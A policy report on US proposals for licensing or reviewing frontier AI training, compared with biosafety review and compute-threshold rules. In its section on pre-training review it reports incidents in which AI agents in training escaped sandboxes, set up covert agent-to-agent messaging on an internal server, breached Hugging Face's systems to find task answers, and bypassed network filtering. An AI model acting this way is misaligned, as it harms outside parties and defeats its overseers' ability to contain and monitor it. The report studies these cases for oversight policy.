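# Proposals for a National Review or Licensing Board for Frontier AI Training

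## What a review board for AI training would do

A review board for frontier AI training would be a public body that examines plans to build the most capable AI models and, in stronger versions, decides whether they may go ahead. The United States has no such body. Since 2023, academics, think tanks, campaign groups and members of Congress have proposed many versions, and there are British and Chinese proposals as well. In this debate, a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, though each proposal sets a different legal threshold.

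The idea is partly based on how governments already regulate dangerous products. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, uses the term "approval regulation" for schemes in which a firm may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experimental evidence. Drug law is the other familiar example. In 1937 an American company shipped a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, and more than 100 people died from an ingredient that nobody had tested for toxicity. A year later Congress required firms to submit safety evidence before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* describes AI developers in 2024 as being in roughly the same position as drug makers before that law, because all testing before sale was voluntary.

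The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug stored in a warehouse harms no one, while a model with access to computers can do damage before its developer sells it. The timing of approval is therefore especially important for AI.

### From pre-training to release

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the computation that sets them. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a very large amount of text, code and images, and adjusts its weights until it predicts the next fragment well. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that trains the model on selected examples so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a person or a grading program scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Much RL now involves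 agents, models that carry out a task over many steps by writing code and using software tools. Developers run agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that are supposed to prevent them from reaching other systems.

Testing continues throughout this process, sometimes with safeguards switched off so the developer can see the model's full capability. A company's own staff normally use a model before any customer does, and some models never leave the company. The last stage is release, when the developer either sells access through an app or a programming interface or publishes the weights, which nobody can then recall.

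An authority could require approval at several points along this path, and what it could examine would differ at each. Before pre-training there is no model to test, so the reviewer can judge only the developer's plans for computers and security and its forecast of what the model will be able to do. During training the reviewer can test a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, and compare the results with the forecast. The authority could also require approval before reinforcement learning with software tools, or before staff use the model inside the company. At release the reviewer can examine the finished model, but by then most of the risks of building it are already present.

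*Certified Safe* proposes licensing both training and release. A developer planning a run above some large amount of computation would first need a training authorisation, a development licence that permits it to train the model. To apply, it would file details of the model, a timeline, estimates of how capability will progress and proof of agreed safety and security measures. The run would be monitored, and while it proceeds the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer would carry out the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A successful applicant would receive a certificate, a release licence that permits it to offer the model to others under conditions that continue after release.

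### If the reviewer says no

People often confuse registration, notification, audit, review and licensing in public arguments about AI. The quickest way to tell them apart is by what happens if the reviewer says no.

| Form | What the developer does | What a "no" does |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Enters the company, model or training run in an official record | There is nothing to refuse, beyond an incomplete form |
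| Notification | Tells an authority about a run or a release, usually in advance | The work goes ahead, though the authority now knows of it |
| Audit | Lets an outsider check whether it keeps its safety duties | The company may face bad publicity, an order to correct the fault or a fine; the model usually stays in use |
| Advisory review | Submits the plan or the model for an expert opinion | The developer, or the official who receives the opinion, may disregard it |
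| Licensing | Waits for permission | The activity is unlawful |

Review is binding only under a licensing system, and a proposal that uses the word "licensed" does not necessarily create one. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and could pay up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to comply. The auditor would hold the licence, rather than the developer. The auditor would check the company against its own published safety plan, so one who thought the plan itself reckless would have no obvious way to stop the training.

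An emergency order is harder to classify. The later FRONTIER Act, from the same two members, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or deployment on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such an order could stop training, as the refusal of a licence could. But a developer who needs a licence must wait for the regulator's approval, whereas one subject to emergency orders could carry on until the Secretary had learned of the danger, gathered the evidence and acted.

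Deadlines can weaken a licensing requirement in much the same way. If a law treats an expired deadline as consent, an understaffed reviewer approves applications by default. The drug law of 1938 gave the regulator only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962.

The ROOT CAUSE Act, which House Republicans introduced in November 2026, is among the weaker proposals. It would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI. The board could recommend changes after an incident but would have no power to regulate or enforce, as ExecutiveGov reported in *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

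### Why some authors want approval before training

A licence at release is simpler to run, because the reviewer has a finished model to test. The first argument for reviewing earlier is the risk of theft. A model's weights are a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model without having paid to train it, and the conditions of a release licence would not bind them. *Certified Safe* therefore calls for security measures to be verified before training begins. The argument is sound, but on its own it supports a security inspection more than a judgement on whether the model should exist, and an ordinary security law could require that inspection without a licence.

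Internal use is a stronger reason not to rely on release licences alone. A developer that never applies for one can still use a model in its own research and on its own computers, and *Certified Safe* puts this kind of unsanctioned deployment first among the difficulties with its scheme. Transformer, an AI policy publication, made the same point based on events in the summer of 2026, writing that AI companies run models internally without guardrails, whatever guardrails apply to their customers.

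Harm can also occur during training and testing, a risk that was easy to dismiss as speculative until 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how that changed. In May, during RL training, an agent left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents began using the server as a message board, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet through it, although OpenAI had not enabled internet access for many of these training environments. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. However, the managers who handled a failure of the same server in early July did not know the significance of the message board, so OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing.

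In the tests, agents had to break into software, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for answers elsewhere. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's monitoring issued an alert on 19 July, almost ten weeks after the first note. The company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

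OpenAI built the model chiefly responsible for the episode to use in internal research and did not intend to release it, so a release licence would not have applied. A licence required before pre-training may not have helped either. OpenAI found that forbidden probing of its systems and unauthorised messages between agents both became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model, which a reviewer reading the plan beforehand would not have seen. The episode is stronger evidence for checks during training, with a duty to report the findings and an official who can order a halt, than for a single review before training starts.

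In a smaller incident on 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the network filtering and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The agent was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's safety case for the run, a structured argument that the activity was acceptably safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's account. A board that approved the run would have relied on this false assumption unless it had sent someone to test the filter.

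Monitoring produced an alert, but the run failed to stop automatically. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Sceptics of licensing can fairly point out that no law required this pause, though the company had restarted its tests in July without understanding what had gone wrong.

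Anthropic and Meta have had incidents similar to OpenAI's. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models got from test environments into other organisations' real systems, and Meta acknowledged one such case. OpenAI has also conceded that as models grow more capable, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also grow", in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*.

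As introduced, the AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the event that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack on Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems after certain incidents. The bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning outside deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model.

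### The main proposals, and where they stood in December 2026

Apart from the executive order, nothing in this list had become law by early December 2026.

- September 2023: Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework, which *Certified Safe* counts among the public endorsements of approval regulation.
- December 2023: Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop drew lessons for AI from American drug regulation in a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.
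- 2024: *Certified Safe* proposed approval before training and again before deployment.
- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, with six-monthly audits.
- June 2026: President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov noted in *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.
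- 23 July 2026: Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, the date and number given in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- 23 July 2026: Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917.
- 23 September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to pause advanced development until a new agency has "model review processes", the phrase that Sanders and Casar use in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.
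- 28 September 2026: Representative Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal guardrails exist, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and said that the pieces of his wider package could reach the House floor as one bill in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 24 November, the Russian business daily Vedomosti reported that Republicans still hoped to pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое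 регулирование ИИ*, 2026).

On 19 November his co-author, Trahan, published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave stricter state laws in place. A week later, Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed. According to Lau and colleagues, the revision would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, was drafting his own testing and audit bill while the Kill Switch Act remained in committee.

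The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. The leading proposals it listed were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reporting, transparency rules and preserving the ability to shut systems down, but not requiring permission before training. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

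## How biosafety and biosecurity review works

For about fifty years, American biologists have had to get approval before doing some dangerous experiments, and some AI proposals cite that system as a precedent. It aims to prevent both the accidental release of dangerous organisms (biosafety) and their theft or misuse (biosecurity). No single authority runs the system. A project may go through a committee at the researcher's university, the agency funding the work and a national panel. Most of the reviewers' power comes from control over federal money.

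| Reviewer | What goes in | Who decides | Does a refusal bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional biosafety committee | A plan for work with engineered genetic material | The institution's own committee | Yes, at institutions with federal grants for such work |
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (1974–2019) | New kinds of genetic experiment, later gene therapy trials | The director of the National Institutes of Health, on the committee's advice | The committee's vote did not; the director's decision did, until 1997 for gene therapy |
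| National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (since 2004) | Questions from the government, including two papers on bird flu | Whoever receives the advice | No |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Registration of laboratories that hold listed pathogens; certain restricted experiments | The health and agriculture departments | Yes, by law, whoever pays for the work |
| P3CO review (from 2017) | Funding proposals that would make a possible pandemic pathogen more dangerous | The funding agency, after a panel's recommendation | The panel's view did not; without the agency's approval there was no grant |
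| Review body under the July 2026 policy | Funding proposals that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research | The funding agency, after the body's recommendation | The body only recommends, but agencies may not fund research in the banned category |
| Life Sciences Research Security Board (a bill) | Federal funding proposals for high-risk research | The board | Yes, for federal money |

### Review inside the institution

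A laboratory that wants to work with engineered genetic material files a plan with its institutional biosafety committee. The plan names the organisms, the intended changes and a containment level, from biosafety level 1 for harmless microbes to level 4 for the deadliest. The committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. It checks the plan, the facilities and the staff's training against guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research.

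The guidelines sort experiments by risk. Some need no review, and others only require the researcher to notify the committee when work starts. Riskier experiments need the committee's approval before they start. A few also need NIH's approval, such as those that give a microbe resistance to a drug doctors rely on to control it.

A committee can therefore stop an experiment, although the guidelines are not a law. NIH (2026), which compares the current guidelines with a proposed replacement, describes the current ones as a condition of its grants. If an institution receives even one grant for this kind of research, the same committee also oversees its other genetic engineering, including work funded by private donors. A company with no NIH money may follow the guidelines voluntarily or ignore them.

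Outright refusals seem to be rare. In *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviews pathogen research. Officials told the auditors that committees at HHS's own laboratories withhold approval until the researcher has dealt with every concern. The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, had not turned down any pathogen project because of its risks. A low count of refusals is weak evidence of how strict reviewers are, since researchers may have changed their plans first. Outsiders had little else to judge by until June 2025, when the National Institutes of Health began requiring institutions to post their committees' minutes online.

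NIH wants biosafety review to cover more organisms but take less time for the safest work. Its draft policy of August 2026 would extend review to naturally occurring human pathogens, which the current guidelines cover only when someone has engineered them. It would also let one committee member approve certain low-risk experiments on the committee's behalf. Institutions would have to post every incident report on a public website. NIH took comments until 19 October, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) says that the final policy will replace the guidelines.

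### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October and issued its first guidelines in 1976. New or unusual experiments went to the committee, which debated them in public and voted. The committee's vote advised the NIH director, who made the final decision and could bind the researcher to it.

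The committee's review role shrank over time. As laboratories gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen, NIH relaxed the guidelines and left more experiments to local committees. The national committee turned to gene therapy in the 1980s. In 1997 NIH gave up its power to approve gene therapy trials, which the FDA already had to authorise, and kept only the public discussion of them. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials, renamed the committee and gave it a broader advisory role.

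An AI board could also delegate routine cases to local reviewers in this way, but it would need to be more cautious about when to do so. Ten years of safe work with one laboratory strain is good evidence about the eleventh year, but ten safe training runs are weaker evidence about the next run if the next model is much more capable.

### The H5N1 papers

The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004 to advise on biological research that could be misused. The board's best-known case concerned H5N1 bird flu, a virus that has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it but seldom passes between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could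 start a pandemic and which mutations health authorities should watch for.

NIH had helped fund both projects, and neither had needed NSABB's approval. The board saw the work only in the autumn of 2011, after the teams had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* and the government had asked for advice on them. It recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that someone could use to repeat the experiments. HHS announced the recommendation on 20 December and passed it to the authors and editors, who were free to disregard it.

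The journals held the papers back while the government looked for a way to share the missing details with scientists who needed them, but officials did not get such a system working. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted about a year. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that the papers should eventually appear in full.

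NSABB reconsidered the papers on 29 and 30 March, after both teams had revised them. Members heard new information in a closed session, then voted 18 to 0 to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The board said that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations might help countries monitor the virus. Michael Osterholm, a board member, later complained to NIH that members had heard only one side. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

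NSABB could not have blocked publication of either paper. It had influence because the editors, the authors and HHS chose to wait for it, and they might have stopped waiting if it had not changed its initial view. The Dutch government had more power. It treated publication of Fouchier's methods as an export of sensitive technology, required him to apply for an export licence and granted one in April.

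Even with binding power over publication, NSABB would have acted too late to prevent the main danger. By the time it met, the altered viruses were already in two laboratories, where an accident or theft could have released them, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. A body that first reviews an AI model when its developer applies to release it would have the same problem.

The United States responded by moving review earlier. On 29 March 2012, the day NSABB reconvened, the government issued a policy on "dual-use research of concern", research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. A companion policy in 2014 required institutions to set up review entities for work with 15 listed pathogens and toxins. If such work could produce any of seven worrying results, such as a more transmissible pathogen, the entity and the researcher had to write a plan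 to reduce the risk.

### The P3CO record

A separate set of accidents in 2014 led to national review. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, and FDA researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. In October the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful.

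HHS replaced the pause in 2017 with a framework for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight", or P3CO. It covered "enhanced" pathogens, which researchers had made more transmissible or virulent, but only if the result was likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in people. It did not cover viruses collected from nature. A proposal first had to pass scientific review at the funding agency. If the agency thought the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" such a pathogen, it referred the proposal to an HHS panel, which weighed risks against benefits. The panel's recommendation was not binding, as The Hill noted in *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*, and the agency made the final decision.

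The panel reviewed four projects, all from NIH. Two had passed scientific review in 2013 but lost their funding for these experiments in the 2014 pause, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, the official record from ASPR, the HHS office that ran the panel. NIH's infectious disease institute released the money for both in 2019. The panel also found part of a third project acceptable with extra precautions, but HHS reports that the institute moved all the money to safer approaches. The fourth project received no funding. According to GAO's summary, the first three were changed or had parts deleted before they were acceptable for HHS funding, so none of the four went ahead exactly as proposed.

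Whether P3CO was strict depends mostly on the proposals that never reached it. Over roughly the same years, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 agents on the dual-use list. Most would not have met P3CO's much narrower definition, but nobody outside the agencies could check how many did. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that HHS had set no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so it could not be sure the panel was seeing every proposal it should. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, wrote that the panel had reviewed only a handful of experiments, allowed almost all of them, and never vetted NIH-funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH has maintained that this work did not meet the definition. The dispute is largely about who applied the definition, because the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided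 whether the panel would review it.

### From the 2024 policy to a ban on federal funding

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy tried to combine these rules in May 2024. Its new policy had one category for dual-use research and another for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It covered many more agents than the earlier list of 15. The researcher would screen the project first, the institution's review entity would check that judgement, and the funding department would then review proposals in the pandemic category.

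The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and most of it is harmless. The order targeted work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety practitioners judged the 2024 policy, describe it as introduced and then quickly rescinded.

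The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and came more than ten months late. It supersedes the 2024 policy, the dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014, and the P3CO guidance. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, weakening the protection vaccines give against it, giving it a new range of hosts, and reviving an extinct pathogen.

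A proposal now goes through these steps:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the work is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research.
2. If it might be, the researcher and the institution's review entity, which must have at least five expert members, write a first analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If the funding agency is interested, they prepare a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it stays out of the banned category.
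4. A single national review body examines the file, normally within 90 days, and recommends a decision.
5. The funding agency decides.

The national body can also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raised no concern. P3CO had no equivalent check on proposals that were not entered into the system. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal grants and its eligibility for new life sciences funding for up to five years.

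If work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research after the grant is awarded, the researcher must stop at once and tell the institution and the agency within 24 hours. This rule may be more useful to an AI board than the initial review. The OpenAI staff who noticed some of the agents' messages before the Hugging Face attack had no such duty.

The definition is still open to argument. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), presents the policy as replacing several subjective standards with a single clear one. But the policy itself replaces fixed lists of pathogens with a judgement about risk, and under a footnote, reviewers are to weigh the possible benefit of new vaccines and drugs against the harm, so two careful committees could disagree about the same experiment. In September, RAND's working paper *A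 Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommended that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria. Infectious disease experts have also objected that the ban could weaken preparations for future outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens* (2026).

Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to create the national review body, but by early December there was no public report that they had done so. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities. The 2025 suspension of this research continues until the new review system and the agencies' detailed guidance are in place.

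### A board whose refusal would bind

The Risky Research Review Act would take the decision away from the funding agencies. Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced it on 5 March 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), the text the committee sent to the full Senate, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, an independent executive-branch agency. The president would appoint its nine members, all US citizens, without regard to party, for up to two four-year terms. They would include five scientists and two national security experts from outside government, along with the board's executive director.

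The board would review federal funding for research on "high-consequence" pathogens if the work might make them more transmissible or more virulent, or if someone could readily misuse the results. The bill names some of these pathogens, including influenza A, Ebola, Nipah and plague, and lists 13 kinds of worrying results. It also covers unlisted pathogens that are likely to spread widely and cause at least moderate disease. A majority of the board could add pathogens and types of research by publishing them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

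According to PolicySoup's summary of the bill, *Risky Research Review Act*, the board's decisions to permit, pause or require changes to federally funded work would be binding. Agencies could not overrule the board, although they could overrule the P3CO panel. Researchers and agencies that ignored the board could lose funding or face debarment, and federal employees could face discipline, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The bill authorises $30 million a year through 2035 and regular GAO audits.

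It has not become law. A Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but that Congress ended without passing it. The committee advanced the current bill on 30 July 2025 and reported it without amendment on 17 September. BillTrack50 lists its placement on the Senate calendar that day as the last action. A House companion was introduced but has not advanced, according to the American Institute of Physics record *Risky Research Review Act of 2025*. Both bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them first.

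Other proposals go further than a board for funding decisions. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes an independent national authority to safeguard the life sciences. GAO has likewise repeated an old recommendation for a single federal entity to evaluate the country's high-containment laboratories, including their privately funded pathogen research. The recommendation was still unimplemented in December 2025.

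### What an AI board could copy

A list of agents or experiments is the easiest feature to borrow. A researcher can see at once whether Ebola is on a list, but can more easily interpret a phrase like "reasonably anticipated" to suit themselves. An AI equivalent might list experiments, such as training a model to find and exploit software flaws without human help. But lists are hard to change quickly without side effects. When SARS-CoV-2 appeared, HHS officials hesitated to add it to the select agent list because ordinary hospitals and testing laboratories would then have faced inspections and extra reporting. GAO explained that the statute let HHS waive those requirements for only 60 days. The Senate bill combines a named list, a general definition and a board that can add to both, which seems better suited to a field that changes as fast as AI.

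When local committees review plans first, the national body doesn't have to read hundreds of routine ones. A developer's internal committee would know its own models and computers better than any federal official. But it would also work for the company, as a university committee works for the institution that wants the grant. P3CO shows what can go wrong when the national panel depends on others to send it cases. An AI board that relied on internal committees would need the power to audit projects they had cleared. The 2026 policy's audits of up to a quarter of negative statements are a good starting point.

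The link to funding is harder to copy for AI. It works in biology because universities depend on federal grants, and an agency can refuse a grant without proving that anyone broke a law. A university that became ineligible for five years would lose funding for far more than one project. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers. The government could threaten their federal contracts, but a company might decide that a powerful model was worth more than those contracts.

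Privately funded biology shows how large this gap can be. The 2026 U.S. Government policy requires institutions that receive federal life sciences funding to look for dangerous research paid for by others and report it each year. Institutions without that funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent review, though failing to do so may count against them if they later seek federal funds. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that Executive Order 14292 called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered. The 2026 policy leaves that strategy to a working group.

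The Federal Select Agent Program is the better model for companies. Because it is based on statute, private laboratories and universities alike must register to hold a listed pathogen. Certain experiments also need prior approval, regardless of who funds them. The program publishes how many restricted experiments it reviewed, approved and denied each year. But its authority covers only listed organisms and toxins, so a laboratory can modify an unlisted virus without its permission. A law on AI training that applied to private developers would face the same difficulty of defining in advance what needs a licence.

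## What would trigger a review

Regulators can't list next year's AI models the way they list dangerous pathogens, because the models don't exist yet. Most American proposals therefore rely on the amount of computation used in training, which the developer can work out in advance. A bill sets a compute threshold, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and its duties apply to models above that threshold. The two common thresholds are 10^25, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26, which is ten times higher.

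### Estimating a training run

Engineers estimate the operations in pre-training with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes two, because the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to change the parameter to improve the prediction takes about four more.

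| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Meta, 2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Neither |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | About 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 only |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Neither |

The formula can mislead a reviewer who knows only a model's advertised size. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Someone who put 671 billion into the formula would get 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model had crossed the lower line.

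The formula also undercounts reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can be trained on them. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six more, for a total of eight. At that rate, Llama 3.1 405B would have needed to generate and train on about 19 trillion tokens after pre-training to reach 10^26 operations, which is more than it was pre-trained on.

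### The lines in the American bills

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Casar, sets the lowest threshold of the four bills compared here. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that the threshold is 10^25 operations or more and that the head of the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust it every year. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, takes the same number from the sponsors' summary.

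The other three bills use 10^26. One is Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Energy Department would test advanced systems. Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills section by section, describes the bill's definitions, and AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists only one action, the bill's introduction on 29 September 2025. Another is Obernolte's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The third, and the oldest of all four, is the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced two weeks before that Congress ended.

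| Bill and status | Compute line | Other conditions | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | How the line moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538, S. 5493), in committee | At least 10^25 | None for the pause; a separate ban depends on capability | The pause would forbid fine-tuning or modifying covered systems | The new secretary adjusts it yearly |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), introduced 2025 | More than 10^26 | The developer designs, produces or modifies the system for commerce | Anyone who modifies a covered system for commerce counts as a developer | The Energy Secretary writes a rule and Congress approves it |
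| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced 2026 | More than 10^26 | A general model trained on broad data; the main duties also depend on the developer's size | Both count towards the total | A Commerce Department official may raise it but not lower it |
| S. 5616, lapsed January 2025 | More than 10^26 in total | General-purpose, or designed for outputs on biology, chemistry, nuclear matters or cyber; accessible to US users | Anyone who fine-tunes a covered model counts as a developer | The Commerce Secretary recommends changes and Congress legislates |

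The FRONTIER Act has the clearest rule on later training. Its computation total for a model includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". A company that stopped pre-training at 9 × 10^25 would still fall under the law if reinforcement learning took the total past 10^26. But the definition does not mention computation spent on other models. Developers often use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and presumably only the smaller model's own training would count towards its total.

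A running total can also cover people whom nobody meant to regulate. If a small company spends an afternoon fine-tuning an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the result is a frontier model on a plain reading of the FRONTIER Act, though the bill's size tests would exempt the company from most of the duties. S. 5616 had no size test and set no minimum amount of fine-tuning, so a university group that adapted an open model could have become a covered developer.

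S. 5616 had another gap because it covered only models "accessible to users in the United States". Lawyers would probably have argued over whether a company's own staff are "users" while an internal model, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, kept running.

The same bill defined a covered data centre as one that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 12 days. Real runs get well below the theoretical maximum, and at 40% of it the same run takes about a month. A threshold for data centres is useful because outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre more easily than they can count the operations inside it, although a developer could avoid the threshold by spreading a run over several smaller sites.

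Two proposals from outside Congress use tiers. Gladstone AI, a company that the State Department paid to write an action plan, recommended in 2024 that developers' duties increase with the computation they use. For example, it suggested that a new agency could outlaw training a little above the level of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, then the strongest models. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill the same year that sorted systems into low, medium, high and extremely high concern. Tiers prevent a developer from going from no duties to all of them by slightly exceeding a single threshold, but they create several thresholds to keep up to date.

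### What efficiency does to a fixed line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

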